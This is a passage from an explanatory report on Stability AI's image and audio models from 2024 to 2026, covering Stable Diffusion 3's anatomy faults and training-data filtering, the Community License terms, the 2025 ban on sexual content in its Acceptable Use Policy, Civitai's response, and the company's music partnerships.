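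In its July *License Update*, Stability AI attributed the faults mainly to "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set", but it published no figures to support this. The research paper offers one reason why some words might have been rare. The developers had replaced half the original captions with ones written by another AI model. They kept the other half because, they acknowledged, AI-written captions can make an image model forget concepts outside the captioning model's knowledge.

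These explanations are compatible. A strict NSFW filter probably removes some harmless pictures of people lying down or wearing little, which could have made lying poses rare in the training set. Stability AI did not say why they were rare.

The best later evidence counts against a simple version of the users' theory. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model twice on about eight million captioned pictures, once with and once without the 1.2 per cent that a classifier had rated unsafe. They compared 30,000 generated images from each version with real photographs, using a standard statistical distance (lower is better). The unfiltered version scored 27.9 and the filtered one 28.1, which they treat as no difference. Two other quality measures also showed no systematic loss from filtering.

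But the study did not test Stable Diffusion 3, and its scores measure general image quality rather than anatomical accuracy. The study's training images also came from other image generators, Flux and Midjourney, and a filter that removes 1.2 per cent of them leaves many images of bodies to learn from. A stricter filter applied to photographs from the web could do more damage. Testing this would require training Stable Diffusion 3 with and without its filter and comparing the anatomy, and only Stability AI had the data to do so.

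### The licence of 5 July

On 5 July 2024 Stability AI replaced both the non-commercial and the Creator terms with a single Community License, which covered Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and other recent models. The company conceded that the model had not met users' expectations and that the commercial licence had caused "confusion and concern". (It edited the June announcement the same day, but left in a sentence that still names the old non-commercial licence.)

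| Commercial terms for small firms | Creator licence, June 2024 | Community License, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 a month | Free |
| Annual revenue | Under $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Funding | Under $1 million | No limit |
| Monthly users | Under 1 million | No limit |
| Images a month | 6,000 | No limit |

**Revenue.** The licence text (Stability AI, 2024) counts all of a firm's revenue, whether or not it comes from the models, plus that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Once the total passes $1 million a year, the licence ends and the firm must request an Enterprise licence, which Stability AI may refuse. This rule appears in the section on commercial use, and Stability AI promises in the *License Update* that non-commercial use remains free. This suggests that a university with a larger income keeps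 its research licence, although the rule read on its own would end it.

Hobbyists and researchers do not have to report anything. The *License Update* only asks commercial users to fill in a short form, but the agreement requires them to register.

Anyone who distributes the model, a fine-tune or a product that uses either must include the licence and display the words "Powered by Stability AI". Customers who receive the model inside a finished product are exempt from the commercial terms, so they no longer risk needing their own licence.

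In the *License Update*, Stability AI promised never to ask people to delete images, fine-tunes or other derived products, even if they never paid. The promise applies only while the Community License covers the user, and excludes anyone who breaks the law or clearly violates the licence or the Acceptable Use Policy, the company's separate list of forbidden uses. The agreement itself contains no such promise. It allows Stability AI to terminate the licence for any breach, clear or not, and the user must then delete the model and all derivative works. The licence also ends if the user sues Stability AI over intellectual property or exceeds the revenue threshold. A firm that exceeds the threshold and fails to get an Enterprise licence must therefore delete its fine-tunes. It can keep its images, because the agreement doesn't count outputs as derivative works.

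The revised licence kept the definition of derivative works that had alarmed Civitai, which includes models derived from "the Model's output". It adds fine-tunes and low-rank adaptations (small add-on files that alter a model's behaviour) as examples, and now states that users own the derivative works they make. Users may not use the model, its derivatives or their outputs "to create or improve any foundational generative AI model", apart from Stability AI's own models and derivatives of them. The non-commercial licence of December 2023 had no such sentence. The agreement does not define "foundational", but the clause plainly covers a rival company that trains a new image model from scratch on Stable Diffusion 3 pictures, even if it owns those pictures.

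A hypothetical studio that earns $900,000 a year and makes 10,000 images a month for clients illustrates the change. Under the June terms, it would have been within the revenue limit but 4,000 images over the monthly cap, so it would have needed an Enterprise licence at whatever price Stability AI quoted. Under the July terms, it would have paid nothing and only had to register. If its revenue later rose above $1 million, it would need an Enterprise licence again, and without one it would have to delete any fine-tunes it had made.

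A startup with $2 million in funding and no revenue was also too large for the Creator licence, regardless of how many images it made. It could use the model for research for free but could not put it into a product. The Community License ignores funding, so the startup could now launch a product without paying until its revenue passed $1 million. However, an investor that holds more than half of the voting shares is an affiliate, and its revenue counts toward that limit.

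### How people responded

Civitai lifted its ban after the revision without buying an Enterprise licence. The new terms had removed the fees and the image cap, and recognised users' ownership of their fine-tunes. The ban had also covered models trained on SD3 outputs. For these, Civitai was relying largely on Stability AI's promise not to demand deletion, which was made in a blog post and might not be honoured by a future owner of the company.

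Stability AI's *License Update* referred to "core open source principles". In *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, a post on Hugging Face, JLouisBiz called this deceptive because a licence that limits commercial use by revenue is not open source. He suggested releasing the basic model under a free-software licence and selling support and specialised models to businesses. He was right by the usual definition of open source, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) records that the Initiative has not approved the Community License. The OpenRAIL licence would also have failed to meet the definition because it forbade certain uses, but it had no revenue limit and, unlike the Community License, could not be revoked.

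By then some of the company's most important users were already planning to do without it. In late June, Civitai, Invoke and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, announced the Open Model Initiative to develop models under more permissive licences. LAION joined as well. ComfyUI's creator had just left Stability AI, according to Diffusion Digest's *The Prodigal Son Returns, SD3's Civitai Hurdles, SD3 Best Practices* (2024). The initiative was little more than a chat server at first, and users' estimates of the cost of training a competitive model ranged from $50,000 to more than $300,000. Some feared that its talk of ethics and consent would lead to the same filtering they blamed for Stable Diffusion 3's faults. The future of PixArt, another open alternative, became less certain when its developers joined Nvidia.

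### Akkaraju's part, and Stable Diffusion 3.5

Diffusion Digest reported on 23 June that Stability AI had a new chief executive, so Akkaraju was appointed at least twelve days before the revision, but no available source shows that he ordered it. The *License Update* is signed "The Stability Team" and mentions no executive's part in the decision. Civitai's ban, the arrival of new investors and the departure of major users to a rival project all happened in the same few weeks, and any of them could have prompted the change.

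Stability AI had promised a much improved model "in the coming weeks", but it did not announce Stable Diffusion 3.5 until October 2024. The announcement included a picture of a woman lying on grass. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* found the new model better than its predecessor and quoted the company's admission that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium "didn't fully meet our standards". Stability AI released two large versions first and scheduled a medium one for 29 October, all under the Community License, and encouraged people to sell their fine-tunes and artwork.

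The documentation for the large version still mentions filtered data. If the filter was as strict as before, the improvement would suggest that filtering alone had not caused the deformed bodies. Stability AI has not published the filtering threshold for either version, so it may have loosened the filter.

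## Use rules and licensing under Akkaraju, 2024 to 2026

Nine months after releasing Stable Diffusion 3.5, Stability AI narrowed what people could do with the model by revising a separate document, its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). The revised policy took effect on 31 July 2025, just over a year after Akkaraju became chief executive. It prohibits using the company's technology to facilitate "content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". The policy gives no reason for the ban beyond a general aim of promoting safe and responsible use, and does not name who decided on it.

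### What the policy forbids

The ban covers lawful images of consenting adults. The policy lists illegal pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent separately, so the wording on sexual acts must apply to other material. Read literally, "relating to" is broad enough that it covers a textbook diagram of intercourse or a storyboard for a film about a rape, and the policy has no exception for art, education or medicine. It does not mention nudity, so a life drawing appears to be allowed.

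Other clauses forbid extreme gore, impersonating people without their consent, passing off AI output as human work, and giving medical advice that no qualified professional has reviewed. A section on AI laws lists practices such as social scoring and building facial recognition databases without consent, and closely follows the prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act.

The policy applies to anyone who uses or distributes the company's technology, whether for business, research or private enjoyment. It explicitly covers people who run the weights on their own machines under a non-commercial, Community or Enterprise licence, and people who use the models through another company's website.

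Civitai described the prohibition on explicit content as one of several new restrictions but did not name the others, so it is uncertain which of the remaining clauses Stability AI added in 2025. By contrast, the OpenRAIL licence's fixed list of prohibited uses includes exploiting or harming minors but not sexual content involving adults.

### How the rules for a downloaded model can change

The Community License requires users to follow the Acceptable Use Policy, a separate document that lists the forbidden uses. Stability AI defines the policy as the document at a particular web address, "as may be updated from time to time". When the company edits that page, it changes the obligations of everyone who has accepted the licence, including people who downloaded a model years before. The policy also applies to fine-tunes and to the pictures that the models produce.

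Suppose an illustrator downloaded Stable Diffusion 3.5 in November 2024 and fine-tuned it to draw erotic comics. If the policy at the time allowed this, she complied with her licence through 30 July 2025. From 31 July, the same use of the same files breached the licence, so Stability AI may end it and require her to delete both the model and her fine-tune.

She might not have known about the rule. The licence does not oblige Stability AI to announce changes to the policy, and hobbyists do not have to register, so the company has no list of people to notify. Courts in different countries might disagree on whether to hold her to a rule she had never seen.

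The ban also weakens Stability AI's July 2024 promise not to demand deletion, because the promise excluded clear violations of the policy and the company can widen that exception by rewriting the policy. Using the illustrator's fine-tune after July 2025 would be a clear violation, so Stability AI could demand that she delete it without breaking the promise. It is less clear whether the company could demand the same for her older pictures, because the policy restricts what people do with the technology and has no clause about images they made before a rule existed. There is no sign that Stability AI has demanded deletion from any individual on these grounds.

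This mechanism predates Akkaraju. Stability AI's *Stable Video Diffusion Non-Commercial Community License Agreement* (2023), dated 21 November, when Mostaque was still in charge, defines the policy in the same updatable form. Stability AI repeated the wording in its February 2025 licence for Stable Virtual Camera. The July 2025 ban was therefore a new use of a power the company already had.

### Which models the ban reaches

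The policy refers to "any" Stability AI technology, which, read literally, would include the oldest Stable Diffusion models. However, those models have their own licences, and the company cannot add to OpenRAIL's list of forbidden uses by changing the policy. Under Stability AI's *Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on the same day as the policy and incorporate it, open-source licence terms prevail where the two conflict.

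The models clearly covered are those Stability AI calls Core Models. Its *Core Models* (2025) lists Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the three versions of 3.5, the fast variants SDXL Turbo and Stable Diffusion Turbo, and video, 3D, audio and language models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the standard SDXL are not on the list, and the page refers users of any unlisted model to that model's own licence.

The families of those two missing models account for most of the explicit use that Kamachee and colleagues found on Civitai. The site counted only 563 fine-tunes and other add-ons, explicit or otherwise, for all the Core Models together. The ban therefore mostly affects models that few people had been using for pornography and does not change the rules for the popular ones.

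The licence defines derivative works broadly, so the ban could apply more widely. It would arguably cover an SDXL fine-tune trained partly on images generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, although that training would be hard to detect from the finished file.

### Civitai's response

Civitai announced its response two days before the policy took effect. In Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the company explained that it had worked up to the deadline to preserve as much content as possible but now had to act to remain compliant. From 30 July it:

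- withdrew the Core Models from its generator, the service that makes images on Civitai's own servers
- withdrew the 563 add-ons from the generator too, but left them available for download
- began removing images rated R or higher that people had made with the Core Models or their derivatives, fewer than 6,000 in all
- barred new images of that kind.

People who had uploaded the images had seven days to save copies. Version 1.5, SDXL and models derived from SDXL stayed available for explicit work.

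Civitai went further than the policy required in some respects. It could have kept the Core Models in its generator for landscapes and portraits, though it would then have had to catch every explicit request. It also used its own rating, which it equates with NSFW, to decide what to remove, so it may have taken down simple nudity that the policy does not mention. This was probably an easy choice, since Civitai noted that the add-ons had "historically seen very limited use".

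The practical effect was limited because anyone could still download any of the 563 add-ons and use it elsewhere to generate content that Civitai no longer would.

### The case for the ban and its limits

The 2025 policy's ban on all sexual content is easier to apply than a rule that depends on consent. A moderator looking at an explicit picture often cannot tell whether it shows a real person, let alone whether that person agreed to it, and may be unable to judge whether a figure is meant to be 17 or 20. Under the ban, the moderator does not need to decide. The ban also fits Mostaque's child-safety argument for the version 2 filter. While the filter acts on the model itself, the policy gives Stability AI contractual grounds to act against companies that sell or host what the filter failed to prevent.

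Stability AI's *Select a license* page, which covers self-hosted models, defends the power to revoke a licence in similar terms. The company argues that without this power it could not meet its own legal obligations or promote safe use of its technology.

Civitai reported "frustration and debate" among its users and promised to keep advocating for creative freedom. The ban rules out lawful adult art, since the policy treats a drawing of two imaginary adults the same way as a faked picture of a real woman. It also affects people who will never make an explicit image. They have now seen that the company can change the rules for a model after they have invested in it, and the next change might affect something they do. The licence revision of July 2024 had met several of Maier's complaints but still allowed the company to make such changes.

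How much the ban prevents depends on where the model runs. On its own services, Stability AI can warn or suspend a user, who may appeal. Its terms for Brand Studio, a service on which customers can train and share add-ons, allow it to remove any add-on at any time without notice. The policy's stated penalty is loss of access to the company's products and services, which would mean little to someone who already has the weights on a private computer and needs nothing further from the company. Stability AI could sue that person, but only if it learned of the violation.

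The policy can therefore influence mainly those with something to lose, such as hosting sites and businesses with paid licences. Even when a hosting site removes models, copies survive elsewhere. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models depicting real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then organised on Discord, downloaded the models during the grace period and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The ban was Civitai's own rule, and it was stricter than the one Civitai applied to the Core Models because it involved taking the files down.

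Outsiders cannot easily check how often Stability AI enforces its policy, a common problem in the industry. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, examined ten leading developers. All ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

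### Professional customers and licensed music

While it tightened these rules, the company was turning toward professional customers. In August 2026, Stability AI (2026) said it made products for "professional creatives across music, gaming, and entertainment". Cheng (2026) reports in *Stability AI CEO* that Akkaraju, who came from the film industry, said at an event for creators that his background helped the company work with Hollywood. Akkaraju also predicted that within a year its tools would be essential to making all music.

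Universal Music and Warner Music each announced a partnership with Stability AI in late 2025 to develop tools for professional musicians, with an emphasis on responsibly trained models. Both companies' logos now appear on Stability AI's home page, which offers audio customers "commercially-safe models". "Safe" here probably means legally safe for the customer. A music generator can be free of copyright problems and still be misused, for example to imitate a singer, and the reverse is also possible.

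Stability AI has a stronger claim to using licensed data for music than for images. On 20 May 2026, the company's Louisa Marshall announced Stable Audio 3.0 in *Meet Stable Audio 3.0, the model family built for artistic experimentation*, describing it as a family of models "trained on fully licensed data" that can produce pieces up to six minutes long. An earlier model, Stable Audio Open, could produce up to 47 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks*.

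The partnerships do not show whose recordings Stability AI used to train the new models. An agreement to develop tools is different from a licence to train on a label's catalogue, and a developer can license music from many other sources. Stability AI was also cautious about music rights before the partnerships. *Audio Generation Clear of Copyrights*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, had already described Stable Audio Open as trained on copyright-free material. Stability AI released that model in June 2024, when the interim leaders were still in charge or about to hand over.

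Getty Images sued Stability AI in the High Court over its image models. During the trial Getty dropped its claim that training them had infringed copyright in Britain. It still claimed secondary infringement, which is dealing in an infringing copy, and argued that the model was such a copy. In November 2025 the judge rejected this claim because the model's weights neither store nor reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty did win narrow trade mark findings over early versions that had generated imitations of its watermarks. It obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and it is unclear whether the Court of Appeal has since ruled. The judgment did not decide whether training on unlicensed pictures is lawful in Britain, so it offers a buyer less reassurance than a licence would.

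In August 2026 the music companies also became shareholders. Dina (2026), in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*, reported that Universal, Warner and Sony Music had joined a $76 million funding round, along with the games company Electronic Arts and AMD Ventures, the chipmaker's investment arm. Stability AI put its total funding "under new leadership" at $232 million, which implies that it had raised about $156 million between the change of management and this round.

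The ban on sexual content came more than a year earlier, and there is no evidence that any of these investors asked for it. A supplier to record labels and games studios has obvious reasons to avoid a reputation for pornography, but Stability AI has not given that as its motive.

### Terms and models in December 2026

Stability AI has revised the policy again. By 30 November 2026 it had moved the July 2025 text to the web address it uses for the prior version. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, captured a successor dated 30 September 2026. The six clauses it quotes, on subjects such as biometric data and hate speech, match the 2025 wording. The ban in the clause on sexual content has probably survived too, but ConductAtlas does not quote that clause, so this is unconfirmed.

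New terms for the company's own services took effect on the same date. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated comparison, reports that they lower the minimum age for audio services from 18 to 13, with parental consent, and forbid users from removing watermarks or other marks of AI origin. ConductAtlas' automated summary of the new use policy still gives 18 as the minimum age for all the company's technology. If both summaries are accurate, the two documents conflict on whether a 15-year-old may use Stable Audio.

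The licence for self-hosted models keeps the revenue limit of July 2024, and the licensing page now confirms that research is free whatever an organisation earns. The page also says that the rule against using the models or their output to build a "foundational" model covers only new model architectures, and exempts fine-tunes and even models retrained from scratch.

| Model | Are the weights open? | Terms |
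|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Yes | Community or Enterprise licence |
| SDXL Turbo, Stable Fast 3D | Yes | Community or Enterprise licence |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Small and Medium | Yes | Community or Enterprise licence |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Large | No | Paid access through Stability AI's servers, or self-hosting for enterprise customers |

The newest image models on the licensing page are the Stable Diffusion 3.5 series, now two years old. In music, the company still publishes weights for new models but keeps the largest for paying customers, much as it did at first with the larger Stable Diffusion 3. It offers other products, such as Brand Studio and Stable Assistant, only as services, and the 2025 terms allow these to include models from other companies.

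Published safety testing is sparse for all of these models. The company's safety page describes training-data filters and checks on its hosted services but gives no test results for any model. It also says the licence for the company's most capable models prohibits "unlawful or exploitative use", which is narrower than the July 2025 policy. The European Open Source AI Index found that the documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mainly explains how to run the model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* (2024), a catalogue entry for Microsoft's cloud customers, cites the company's own analysis to claim that the model leads the market in following prompts. The 2025 transparency report remains the main published account of safety tests, but its figures cover child-safety testing of the company's models as a group, so readers cannot use them to compare Stable Diffusion 3.5 with Stable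 Audio 3.0.
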